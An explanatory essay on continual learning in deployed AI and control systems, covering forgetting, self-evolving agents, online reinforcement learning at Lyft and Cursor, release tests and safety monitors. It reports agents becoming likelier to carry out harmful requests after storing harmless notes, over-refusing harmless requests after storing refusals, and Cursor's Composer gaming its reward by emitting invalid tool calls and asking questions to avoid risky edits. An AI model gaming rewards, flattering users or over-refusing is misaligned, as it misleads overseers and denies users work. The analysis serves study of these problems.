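The smallest example has two parameters. A model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights starting at zero. For task A, it must output 2 when both inputs are 1, and ordinary training leads to w₁ = w₂ = 1. For task B, it must output 3 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. Training on B alone then raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ unchanged, because w₂ doesn't affect that output. The model now gets B right but outputs 4 on task A. The values w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1 would have solved both tasks, but the data for B contain no information about w₂.

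Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated the effect in 1989 with a network that learned to add 1 to single-digit numbers, then to add 2. As it learned the second set of sums, it lost the ability to do the first. Early in the second round, it got worse even at 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which belonged to both sets.

The most reliable remedy is to mix old examples into the new training data. In the small example, this leads to the values that solve both tasks. If the old data are no longer available, developers can instead penalise changes to parameters that mattered before. Elastic weight consolidation, a method from 2017, minimises

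new loss + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²,

where Fᵢ estimates how important parameter i was for the old tasks and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This resembles leakage in a flight controller, except that the pull is towards the old values and is stronger for important parameters. It is a compromise. With equal penalties of moderate strength, w₁ in the example ends at 2, and the model is off by 1 on both tasks.

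Large language models also forget, and how much they forget depends on the training method. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared reinforcement learning with training on example answers. At the same level of skill on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities. Forgetting was closely related to how far a model's answers on the new task had moved from those it gave before training. Developers can measure that distance without testing every old ability.

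Loss of plasticity is a different problem, in which a network gradually gets worse at learning new things. One reason is that some of its units stop responding to their inputs. A common type of unit outputs the larger of zero and wx + b. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, w is 2, and training on some task has pushed b down to −10. The unit then outputs zero for every input, and small changes to w or b don't change that. Training adjusts w and b based on how small changes to them affect the output, so it can't make the unit respond again.

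Dohare, Sutton and colleagues measured this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to distinguish two kinds of image. Accuracy was as high as 89% on early tasks but had fallen to 77% by the 2,000th, about the level of a simple linear model. Forgetting can't explain the decline, because they tested the network on each task immediately after training on it. The network stayed able to learn when they continually reset a small number of little-used units to random values.

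More training can also make a language model harder to adapt, although the mechanism seems to differ. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer and colleagues compared versions of a small open model trained on 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens of text. After further training to follow instructions, the version trained on more text did over 2% worse on several standard tests. They attribute this to its parameters having become more sensitive to change, whereas a dead unit hardly changes at all.

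### Agents that learn from their own successes

An agent can also adapt without changing its parameters, by storing notes on finished tasks and consulting them later. Researchers call such agents self-evolving. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested whether harmless experience makes these agents less safe. The agents first did ordinary tasks on websites or in a simulated household and stored what had worked. The researchers then gave them harmful requests and measured how often they complied. GPT-4o graded the results, and its grades closely matched human grades.

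The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses before and after the agents received their notes. The first two tests concern the web, and the third concerns the household. Each agent consulted the three most relevant notes at every step.

| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
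| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 → 76.0 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0 → 73.0 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

All 21 differences go in the same direction, though some are small. The average rise was about 12 percentage points on BrowserART, 3 on Agent-SafetyBench and 8 on SafeAgentBench. In a second set-up, where the agents kept adding notes as they worked, unsafe behaviour rose quickly at first and then stayed high, and no model returned to its original level. With GPT-4o, consulting more notes at a time made the agent less safe, even though each note was harmless.

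Longer prompts can also distract a model, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate of unsafe responses on BrowserART was 37% without notes, 51% with notes from the second set-up and 38% with the extra instructions. The other four models in this comparison showed a similar pattern, so the content of the notes was responsible.

The researchers then read the cases in which notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. For GPT-4o on BrowserART, 45% of these cases involved steps that are usually harmless but dangerous in some settings, such as lighting a flame. In another 50%, the notes supplied a general routine for completing a task. The notes described how to carry out tasks but contained no examples of when to refuse, which made the agents more likely to act.

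In the remaining cases, the agent had earlier failed to carry out the harmful request only because its commands were malformed, and the notes fixed their format. Such cases made up 5% for GPT-4o on BrowserART but between 18% and 39% for the seven models in the household setting. A substantial part of the rise in the household setting therefore reflects greater competence, and the earlier rate had made those agents look more cautious than they were. The practical risk is the same either way, because the agent now does what it was asked.

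When agents also received harmful tasks and stored their refusals, their unsafe behaviour fell, but they began to refuse harmless requests. Storing examples of harmful tasks they had carried out made them even less safe.

### Adapting the safety rules as well

Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCoEvo*, keep the agent's model fixed and let the safety system around it learn. One part of that system is a set of written rules, permissions and notes about risks, which the system revises after every task. The other is a guard, a separate model that judges whether a proposed action is safe. After the first 512 tasks, they retrain the guard on its past judgments and their outcomes, with a larger penalty for approving a dangerous action than for blocking a safe one. The training also penalises the guard for moving too far from its original version, which serves much the same purpose as leakage.

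They tested the method on a sequence of 1,024 tasks, many of which included an attack on the agent. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. SHE is an earlier method that also revises written safety rules from experience.

| Safety system | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 22.7% | 19.2% |
| Fixed guard only | 28.1% | 26.8% | 24.6% |
| SHE | 24.1% | 63.9% | 54.4% |
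| SafeCoEvo, nothing updated | 28.4% | 43.8% | 39.6% |
| SafeCoEvo, rules updated | 18.0% | 75.2% | 67.2% |
| SafeCoEvo, rules and guard updated | 14.0% | 76.1% | 70.0% |

Updating the rules accounts for most of the improvement over the frozen version. The guard's contribution looks small partly because retraining could affect only the second half of the sequence. If unsafe outcomes in the first half were equally common with and without retraining, then retraining cut them in the second half from about 17% to 9%. The agent also completed more tasks as it became safer, so the safety gain did not come from blocking everything.

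This is a promising answer to the problem Zhao and colleagues found, but it doesn't test that problem directly. Their agents learned from harmless tasks alone, while SafeCoEvo was told after every task whether the outcome was safe. In the field, such feedback is often late or missing, and a completed task doesn't show whether the agent took an unsafe step along the way. The same six attack scenarios also recurred throughout the sequence, so these figures don't show how well the method works against a new kind of attack. One task in seven still had an unsafe outcome at the end of the sequence.

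### How far the comparison goes

The drifting controller, the forgetting network and the self-evolving agent each adapt to a measure that leaves out something important, so the measure can improve while the omitted quality gets worse. The controller's error does not show how close K is to 17, the loss on task B does not measure performance on task A, and success at harmless tasks does not show whether the agent refuses when it should.

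The remedies are similar for the same reason. Some add the missing information, such as varied commands, old training examples and stored refusals. Others limit how much the system can change, such as bounds on the gains and the penalty on the guard. But limits also slow useful adaptation, and extra information can cause the opposite error, as it did when agents with stored refusals turned down harmless requests.

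The X-15 fits this pattern less well. The MH-96 monitored oscillation, the danger that destroyed the aircraft, but couldn't respond correctly at its limits and so failed to control it. Loss of plasticity doesn't fit either, because in that case the network adapts too little.

The cases also differ in what engineers can calculate. Anyone who knows the simulated controller's fast dynamics can work out the limit on K in one line, but no such equation exists for an agent's willingness to refuse, so its developers have to test the effect of each new batch of notes.

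An agent's harmful notes are at least easy to remove. They don't change the model's parameters, so deleting them ends their influence on later tasks, though it doesn't undo what the agent has already done. Restoring what a network has forgotten requires a saved copy of its earlier parameters or another round of training.

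## Should a deployed system be frozen or go on learning?

An update can damage a system, but a frozen system may get worse as the world changes and its training data becomes outdated. Behdin and colleagues therefore argue that many deployed systems should never stop learning.

Their argument concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system uses rewards for its actions to adjust its policy, the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. Unlike a spam filter trained on marked emails, such a system isn't given the correct answer. A ride-hailing program learns what matching a driver with a rider earned, but not what a different match would have earned. Most of these systems learn only before release and then keep the same policy, which Behdin and colleagues call "train-then-fix".

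### The argument for never stopping

Behdin and colleagues limit their claim to what they call measurable deployment. The world must be too complex for the system to find a perfect policy with its data, time and computing power, and the system must keep receiving a trustworthy reward after release. Checkers doesn't qualify, because researchers have solved the game and a perfect program has nothing left to learn. A robot vacuum cleaner in a private home may not qualify either, because it rarely gets reliable feedback.

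They list four sources of change after release:

- The system's own actions change its surroundings. If a recommendation system keeps suggesting one kind of video, users' tastes may shift.
- The surroundings change for other reasons, such as the seasons, worn machine parts or new regulations.
- The goals change. A company may add a safety rule or give one objective more weight, so the same behaviour earns a different reward.
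- New situations arise that training didn't cover, including rare disasters.

The argument is that no policy within the system's reach is best in every situation it will meet, so any fixed policy will sometimes be inadequate as situations and goals change. The reward measures how well the system is doing at those times. The best possible learner will therefore keep using the reward, and a system that stops learning will perform worse than it could.

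That conclusion is about the best possible learner, but a developer has a particular algorithm, which may forget old skills or learn bad behavior. The argument is a reason to test continued learning, but the developer can't use it to predict the result.

The four sources also don't support the conclusion equally. Continued learning helps most with gradual or recurring changes. In a sudden disaster, the reward arrives after the damage, so the system needs a fallback more than a learning rule. When goals change, people have to rewrite the reward before the system can learn anything from it.

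Behdin and colleagues illustrate their case with a simulated pendulum that a program must swing upright. They compared a program that kept learning for 250,000 steps with frozen copies of its policy taken every 30,000 steps. On an ordinary pendulum, the later frozen copies did as well as the learner. When the joint gradually rusted, the frozen copies fell behind because they had not learned to push hard enough. The pattern held across 30 runs. In this simulation, however, the reward was immediate and exact, and a failed swing harmed nobody. In the field, rewards are often delayed or inexact, and failures often cause harm.

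### Lyft's matching system

One of their two main examples from industry is the matching software that Lyft introduced in 2021. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, explain how it works. Every few seconds, it collects the waiting riders and available drivers and chooses the set of matches with the highest total value. The earlier version took little account of where a ride would leave the driver. The new one estimates V, the amount that a driver in a given place at a given time will earn from then on. After each match, it revises the estimate:

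V(start) ← V(start) + α · [ fare + γᵈ · V(destination) − V(start) ].

The learning rate α sets how far one ride can move the estimate, and γᵈ slightly discounts earnings that come after a ride of length d. Suppose drivers in Oakland at 7 a.m. earn $225 on average over the rest of their shift. A driver takes a $45 ride to San Francisco, where expected earnings for the rest of the shift are $200 after discounting. The ride was worth $245, or $20 more than expected. With α = 0.1, the estimate for Oakland at 7 a.m. rises by $2 to $227.

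The estimates can adjust to unusual events. Over New Year in Miami, when demand rose and drivers were scarce, they climbed above the previous week's level and then fell again.

Lyft tested the software in all its regions with a month-long switchback experiment. After each switch to the new software, most measures took two to three hours to settle, so the company needed unusually long test periods of more than four hours. With the new software, the share of requests for which Lyft found no driver fell by 13%, and riders cancelled 3% less often. Lyft estimated the added revenue at more than $30 million a year, using internal models that outsiders can't check.

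The experiment is good evidence that the new software beat the old, but much weaker evidence for continued learning, because the new software differed in two ways. It considered where rides would leave drivers, and it updated its estimates all the time. Lyft could have separated the two effects by also testing a version that considered destinations but kept its estimates fixed for a week. Azagirre and colleagues mention earlier ride-hailing systems that worked like this but don't report a comparison with one.

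Lyft also let the software learn only the value estimates, which were weighted sums of factors such as location, time and type of vehicle. The procedure for choosing matches from those values stayed the same. Azagirre and colleagues rejected neural networks for the estimates because they weren't transparent enough for such a critical component. Even so, an early version recommended poor matches in a fair number of cases because it left out some complexities of the market.

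Azagirre and colleagues call their system the first documented ride-hailing matcher that learns in real time. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (2022) makes a similar claim about online learning for dispatch in a major international market, so Lyft's success may not be unique.

### Cursor's suggestions

The other main example is Cursor Tab. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the tool shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

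0.75 · p − 0.25 · (1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Training therefore favours showing a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also accounts for the suggestion's length and the possibility of jumping to other places in the code.

Cursor's training method requires data from the current version of the model, so after each update the company has to release the new version and collect fresh reactions. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that this need comes from the method and not from the environment. The update cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours therefore doesn't mean that programmers' needs change that quickly.

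The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. This implies that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). For example, if the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300, the new one would make 790 in the same situations and users would accept about 303. Rejections would fall from 700 to 487. Users benefit from fewer interruptions, but they don't get noticeably more code that they want.

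Jain compares the new model with its predecessor but doesn't report how a frozen copy of the new model would have done, so the improvement might come from one good round of training on user reactions. To find out, Cursor could keep 1% of users on Monday's version for a month and compare it with the latest version on the same days. If the two did equally well, the company could update much less often.

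Users' acceptance of suggestions is also part of both the reward and the reported result. In *The road to better completions*, GitHub says that focusing heavily on acceptance could favour many short, simple suggestions in its competing tool, Copilot, so it also began to measure how much of the accepted text stayed in the code. The reward can also come from an automatic grader instead of live reactions. GitHub used one in reinforcement learning to judge suggestions on unlabelled samples of code. Developers can train this way without releasing each intermediate version to users.

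### Is scheduled retraining enough?

Many companies already retrain their systems at regular intervals, and Behdin and colleagues accept this as a legitimate form of continual learning. But they object that people usually decide when and how it happens, which limits it to what those people know. They would prefer the system to determine for itself when an update is worthwhile, especially where people know little, as in exploring other planets.

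Both sides accept that deployed systems must change, so the dispute is over how often and who decides. In Poenaru-Olaru's case study at ING, retraining on a fixed schedule usually worked better than retraining in response to drift alarms. A more sophisticated learner might time its updates better, but developers would have to show this for each system.

Behdin and colleagues recommend that practitioners use continual learning if three conditions hold: the system gets continuing feedback, its performance declines without intervention, and periodic retraining is costly, slow or insufficient. Some of the models of hospital traffic that Vela and colleagues studied kept almost the same error for years, so they would not meet the second condition.

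### When the reward is missing or wrong

Behdin and colleagues accept that a system has nothing to learn from if no reward arrives. They point to research on learning from partial feedback, in which the system also learns to predict the missing rewards, but they describe this as an open problem under the realistic assumptions they favour. They also restrict their claim to rewards that developers can trust. This excludes many of the cases where the decision is hardest, because a wrong reward often looks like a good one until the system has learned to exploit it.

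Cursor ran into this with Composer, a model that carries out programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe two cases in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, one of which involved the tool calls Composer writes to read a file or run a command. These calls must be in a valid format, and Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid ones. An invalid call on a task that Composer would probably fail therefore avoided a negative reward, and training made such calls more common. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

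In the other case, part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits. Asking the user a question carried no penalty, so the model increasingly asked questions instead of making risky edits. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward limited them, so the share of replies with edits would have kept falling. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks harder to get away with, because real users notice when the work isn't done. That is plausible for broken code, but less so for behaviour that users like, such as the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

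Composer's training cycle takes about five hours and includes automatic tests before each release. In A/B tests, the share of its edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies from users fell by 3.13%. These gains are small, and Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error.

### Does decay make continuous updating safer?

Developers can study a frozen system at length, and their findings still apply because the system doesn't change. But Behdin and colleagues argue that fixed policies aren't a safer alternative, because they either degrade or need human intervention, and both carry risks. They also cite a large body of research on safe reinforcement learning as a sign that adaptation is necessary for safety.

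Permanently freezing a system can be unsafe, and no one can test a frozen system completely. But a decline in a frozen system's performance doesn't by itself show that continuous updating is safer. Human intervention has its own risks, but it is also how companies catch bad updates. Research on safe learning exists partly because systems can do dangerous things while they learn.

An invented example shows what the comparison depends on. Suppose a frozen system's error rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a week, and the company retrains it every four weeks. Its error rate is then 0.2 points higher on average than if it were always up to date. A system that updates every day avoids this loss. But suppose one update in 200 introduces a fault that adds 10 points to the error rate, and staff take five days to notice and remove it. The average cost is

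10 × 5 / 200 = 0.25 points,

so daily updating is slightly worse. If staff notice within a day, the cost falls to 0.05 points and daily updating is clearly better.

The case for frequent updates is therefore strongest when the world changes fast, errors show up quickly and each mistake does little harm. Ride-hailing and code suggestions come close to meeting these conditions. Kopanitsa's hospital systems lost accuracy over months, and a hospital may wait weeks to learn whether a prediction was right, so retraining with thorough checks looks safer there. Average error also doesn't distinguish many small mistakes from one fatal one. If a single bad update could kill someone, the chance of a fault would have to be much lower than 1 in 200 to justify daily updates.

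### Changing the memory instead

A company can also keep a model's parameters fixed and change the text it is given. In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a request and adds them to the prompt. If a supplier changes its return policy, staff replace one document, and the next answer can use the new policy. Notes from earlier tasks can be added to the prompt in a similar way.

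*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) proposes combining a memory outside the model with occasional training. The memory holds recent facts, users' preferences and the state of current tasks, all of which people can correct or delete. Rules cover who can read and write to the memory, where each item came from and when it expires. If patterns prove stable, developers may later change the model's parameters to reflect them, but they do this less often and test each change against earlier behaviour. The idea borrows from a theory of human memory, in which people store individual events quickly and build up general knowledge slowly.

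The proposal is conceptual, and Abbas and colleagues report no experiments. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) provides more direct evidence by comparing eight ways of adapting Qwen3-8B, a small open language model. Some methods rewrote the model's instructions or kept a written list of lessons, while others changed its parameters.

In one test, the model learned to use tools, then to answer finance questions, then biology questions. A method that rewrote the instructions raised the finance score by almost 40% in the finance stage, but nearly all of this gain disappeared after the biology stage. Rewriting instructions can therefore cause forgetting too, if new text replaces or crowds out the old. Only self-distillation ended at or above the starting level on all three tasks. It trains the model's parameters on new material while pulling the model's answers towards those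 of its previous version.

Another test used facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. Self-distillation showed no sign of damaging the model's knowledge of unchanged facts once the researchers cleaned the data and scored answers more finely. In the first analysis, the model's score on those facts had fallen from about 0.30 to 0.15, but some of the "changed facts" were only reformatted text, and partly correct answers received no credit. After the cleaning, two methods that trained the model on its own scored answers reached about 0.22 on the last month's changes, compared with 0.17 for the original model. Most other methods stayed close to the original. These cleaned results come from a single run.

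The quality of the reward mattered a great deal. One of those two methods, a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, got worse when the task was to predict from a company's annual report whether its share price would rise. Luck plays a large part in share prices, so training often rewarded bad reasoning. Self-distillation reached about 62% accuracy on later years, but there were only 50 test reports per year, so the margin of error is about 13 points.

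On three-step tasks in a copy of an email program, a written list of lessons raised a larger model's success rate from 32.4% to 46.5%. Training a smaller model on a stronger model's successful attempts raised its rate from zero to 40%. The results aren't directly comparable because the models differ, but both methods can help an agent.

The researchers conclude that changing prompts alone is not enough in most of the settings they tested. They tested one small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and stronger models may make better use of written lessons. The study also didn't include a system that looks up current documents, which would be the natural remedy for changed facts, so it is better evidence about the limits of written lessons than about the limits of retrieval.

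### Reversibility, cost and what each can learn

| | Changing memory or documents | Changing parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Suited to | facts, preferences, current procedures | skills, habits, timing, patterns across many cases |
| Undoing a mistake | delete or correct one item | restore an earlier version and lose later learning |
| Main cost | longer prompts at every request | training and testing each version |
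| Particular risks | stale or planted documents, leaks of stored data | forgetting, faults that are hard to locate |

If Cursor discovered that something went wrong in Tab's training three days ago, the last good version would be 36 to 48 versions back, at 1.5 to 2 hours per cycle. Restoring it would be easy if the company had saved a copy, but three days of learning would be lost. The company couldn't simply reuse the reactions collected since then, because its training method needs data from the version it is training. When a system stores what it learns as notes, staff can delete a faulty note on its own, but only if they find every copy, including summaries the system wrote from the original. To do that, they need a record of where each item came from.

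Whether memory or further training is cheaper depends on the number of requests. Suppose the stored lessons add 2,000 tokens to each prompt, at $1 per million tokens. They would cost 0.2 cents per request, or $20 a day for a product with 10,000 daily requests. At Cursor Tab's 400 million requests a day, they would cost $800,000 a day. In the Qwen study, each stage of training took at most an hour on a machine with eight processors. At an assumed $3 per processor-hour, each stage would cost no more than $24, though collecting 670 labels at $1 each to test the new version would add $670. A small business will usually find memory cheaper, while a very large one has a strong reason to train lasting lessons into the parameters.

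Memory also brings security problems. Abbas and colleagues cite attacks that extract private information from agents' memories, and warn that an attacker can plant false documents in a collection. An answer based on a planted or outdated document may look especially trustworthy because it cites a source. Since even harmless notes made agents less safe in Zhao and colleagues' study, companies need to test changes to memory as well.

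A company could use both routes for a customer service assistant. It would add a new return policy to the assistant's documents immediately, and staff could correct the entry within minutes. If the assistant kept misreading policies of every kind, editing one document would not fix the problem, but the company could train the model on examples of the mistake before the next scheduled release.

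## How can a system that keeps changing be approved?

A shop can change its customer service assistant without asking anyone, but a medical device usually needs approval before doctors may use it. That approval rests on tests of one version. Once the device changes, the version in use is no longer the one that was tested.

Some of the old evidence still counts if the change is small. If two versions of a system give different answers on a share d of a set of inputs, their error rates on the whole set can differ by at most d, because they make the same mistakes on the rest. Developers can measure d without knowing the correct answers by running both versions on the same inputs. If d is 0.5%, an error rate of 10% can rise to at most 10.5%.

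The same calculation is less useful for rare failures. If tests had shown that the old version fails dangerously less than once in 10,000 cases, the limit for the new one would be 51 in 10,000. To keep the limit down to 2 in 10,000, the developers would have to show that the versions disagree less than once in 10,000 cases. That would take about 30,000 inputs with no disagreements, by the 3/n rule, and an update that changes so little is hardly worth releasing.

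### Mistakes hidden by a better average

As the earlier example of format failures showed, an update can introduce new mistakes while the average improves. Comparing the two versions case by case reveals how many. Here, accuracy rises from 90% to 92%:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 8,700 | 300 | 9,000 |
| Old version wrong | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
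| Total | 9,200 | 800 | 10,000 |

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls the 300 cases that went from right to wrong negative flips. The negative flip rate is their share of all cases:

NFR = 300 / 10,000 = 3%.

From the two accuracy figures, we can tell only that there were 200 more improvements than negative flips. The number of negative flips could be anything from 0 to 800. If the two versions made unrelated mistakes, it would be about 720, since the new version would get 8% of the 9,000 cases the old version got right wrong. Extra training data does not necessarily prevent negative flips. *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) measures them in models trained on more data than their predecessors.

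A new mistake can do more harm than an old one because people have adjusted to the old version. A radiologist who knows that a program misses small wrist fractures will check wrists himself. If an update fixes that problem but makes the program miss broken ribs, he will be checking the wrong place. The program may not alert him to the new mistakes either. *ELODI* (2022) notes that negative flips (cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong) include high-confidence mistakes as well as borderline ones, so a program that refers only doubtful cases to him would not refer many of them.

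An update can introduce some weaknesses that don't show up as flips. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes cases that the new model still gets right, but that a small, deliberate change to the input can now turn into errors. Finding these cases requires attacking both the old and new models and comparing the results.

To test for negative flips, developers keep a set of cases that the old version got right and run every candidate on them. With 1,000 such cases, the update above would produce about 33 flips, few enough for a person to read. If the flips are scattered, the developers may accept them for the sake of the improvements. If 25 of the 33 are children's scans, the developers should block the release. A rule that allowed no flips would block nearly every update, including this one, which corrects 500 errors.

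Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so developers also have to compare the old version with itself before comparing it with a new one. If a model has a 95% chance of getting each case right, two runs of the same version will show, on average, 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75% negative flips (cases that were right in the first run and wrong in the second). Developers also need to add new cases regularly, because if they keep adjusting candidates until one passes the same collection, they are fitting the model to the test.

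Developers can also reduce flips during training. In ELODI, they train several copies of a model from different random starting points and use this group to train a single model. This model has significantly fewer negative flips relative to the old one and takes no more compute to run than an ordinary model, but training all the copies takes a lot of compute.

### Releasing a policy only if old data support it

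Flip tests need correct answers to compare against, and systems that learn from rewards don't have them. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) showed how to evaluate a new policy using records of the old one, before any customer encounters it.

Each record is a trajectory, a sequence of situations s, actions a and rewards, with a total return R between 0 and 1. The method gives each trajectory a weight, the probability that the new policy would have taken those actions divided by the probability under the old one:

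w = product over all steps t of π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ).

The average of w · R estimates how well the new policy would do. It is the same idea as reweighting photos from the wildlife cameras, applied to actions instead of inputs.

For example, a website shows offer A to 80% of visitors and offer B to 20%. Of the visitors who see A, 10% buy something, and of those who see B, 15% do, so 11% buy overall. A new policy would show A to 20% and B to 80%. The weights are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for A and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for B. Among 1,000 past visitors, 80 bought after seeing A and 30 after seeing B, so the estimate for the new policy is (80 × 0.25 + 30 × 4) / 1,000 = 14%.

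That looks better than 11%, but it depends heavily on 30 purchases that each count four times. The method therefore calculates a lower bound that the true value will exceed with, say, 95% confidence. A normal approximation puts this bound at 10.5%, which is below 11%, so the website keeps its old policy. With about 1,400 visitors, the bound would typically reach 11% and the company could release the new policy. An ordinary trial would need only about 360 visitors, but all of them would get a policy that might be worse.

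The bound becomes very loose when the policies differ a lot over many steps, because the weights multiply. Suppose each visitor sees ten offers in a row. A visitor who happens to see B ten times gets a weight of 4¹⁰, or about a million, but the old policy produces such a visitor only once in about ten million. The records will almost certainly contain none, and the visitors they do contain mostly have weights near zero. Effective sample size shows how much data is lost. The middle rows of this table use mixtures of the two policies:

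| Candidate policy | Old records worth one trial of the candidate |
|---|---|
| Old policy unchanged | 1 |
| 10% of the way to the new policy | 1.25 |
| Halfway | 87 |
| New policy | 131,000 |

Small steps are therefore much easier to approve than large ones. Thomas and colleagues use such mixtures when data are scarce, and base the size of the step on the data. They search for the best candidate on a fifth of the records and test it on the rest, because a candidate chosen and tested on the same records could pass by luck.

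The paper compares three ways of calculating the bound. The strictest makes no false assumptions but is very cautious. On a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, it never allowed a change with 50 trajectories, but it did with 900. Limiting the search to mixtures cut the number needed to 400. A method based on resampling the records could approve improvements with as few as 50, but its guarantee is only approximate. In practice, all three methods stayed well within the 5% limit on wrongly approving a worse policy, with error rates under 0.6% on the car task and zero on the other two.

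The 5% risk applies to each test. The original paper put the risk over a series of k tests at no more than twice that figure. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to k times, so after 20 tests the limit reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. A product that updates every two hours, like Cursor Tab, would run 4,380 tests a year. To keep the yearly risk at 5%, each test would need a risk of about 0.001%, and the website in the example would need about 9,300 visitors per test instead of 1,400.

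Thomas and colleagues also assume that the world doesn't change between the old records and the new release, but change is a common reason to update. If visitors have lost interest in offer B, the bound applies to last month's visitors and may not hold for current ones. The bound covers only the average return, so a policy can pass while doing worse for some people.

Later methods keep the old policy wherever there is little evidence. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) changes the probability of an action in a given situation only if the records show it being taken there often enough. This requires knowing how the old policy chose its actions, but if the policy was a group of employees, nobody may have written that down. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) instead estimates the old policy from its records.

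*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) lets the new policy abstain in uncertain cases, uses the old policy's choices in those cases, and releases the combined policy only if the lower bound on its gain over the old policy is above zero. In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, the error rate stayed at or below 5%. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies a similar release rule to automated driving, where the rule isn't enough on its own because a system can perform better on average and still cause a rare fatal crash.

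### A simple controller in reserve

Physical systems can have a safeguard that doesn't depend on which version of the learned controller is running. The learned controller operates the machine most of the time, while a monitor checks how close the machine is to a safety limit. If the machine gets too close, a simple controller that engineers have verified takes over. One such design is the Simplex architecture.

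Take a warehouse vehicle that must never hit a wall. Its top speed is v, its brakes slow it by b, switching controllers takes τ seconds, and the distance sensor can be wrong by m metres. The monitor has to hand over to the braking controller when the measured distance falls to

v² / (2b) + v · τ + m.

At 10 metres per second, with b = 5, τ = 0.2 and m = 1, this is 10 + 2 + 1 = 13 metres. The learned controller can change every hour without affecting this calculation, so inspectors don't have to approve each version. They only need to check the brakes, the sensor and the few lines of code that compare two numbers.

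However, the engineers need in advance a precise definition of the danger, a model of how the machine moves, a description of the worst conditions it will meet, and a fallback that is safe from every state in which it might take over. If the floor is wet and the brakes work half as well, the vehicle in the example could hit the wall at about 7 metres per second. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, warns that systems can fail when the assumptions in their models don't hold, and asks developers to state these assumptions explicitly.

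The monitor's speed also matters. A monitor that analyses camera images with a large neural network might take half a second, and the vehicle would then travel five metres before braking instead of two. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots controlled by models that combine vision and language, points out that such delays can make a correct safety decision come too late.

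The monitor must also be able to detect the danger. A monitor that used the same perception software as Waymo's cars would have missed the construction zones too. Stopping is not always safe either, as the cars that blocked San Francisco's junctions showed.

A cautious limit makes takeovers more frequent, which may make the machine useless or cause other hazards. Developers can compare versions by counting takeovers. If takeovers rise from 2 to 20 a day after an update, the new controller is probably driving closer to the limit, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

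### The American answer for medical devices

In the United States, a manufacturer must generally apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets it get certain changes authorised in advance, together with the original device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for three parts:

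- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer plans to make;
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing each change, with pass marks set in advance;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes and of how the tests will control those risks.

A maker of software that detects pneumonia on X-rays might plan to retrain it for a new type of scanner. The protocol could require the retrained version to find at least 90% of pneumonias in a test on 2,000 images from hospitals that supplied no training data, with the detection rate falling by no more than two percentage points in any age group. If it passes, the company can release it without another application; otherwise the old version stays in use.

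Releasing it anyway would deviate from the plan. FDA generally regards a device changed this way as "adulterated and misbranded", and can respond with seizure or an injunction. A manufacturer may choose not to use the plan. The guidance isn't binding, but a statute gives FDA the power to authorise such plans.

One rule prevents a series of small changes from lowering the standard. FDA clears many new devices because they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If that older device has changed under a plan, FDA compares the new device with the version it authorised before those changes, unless it has since reviewed the changed device separately.

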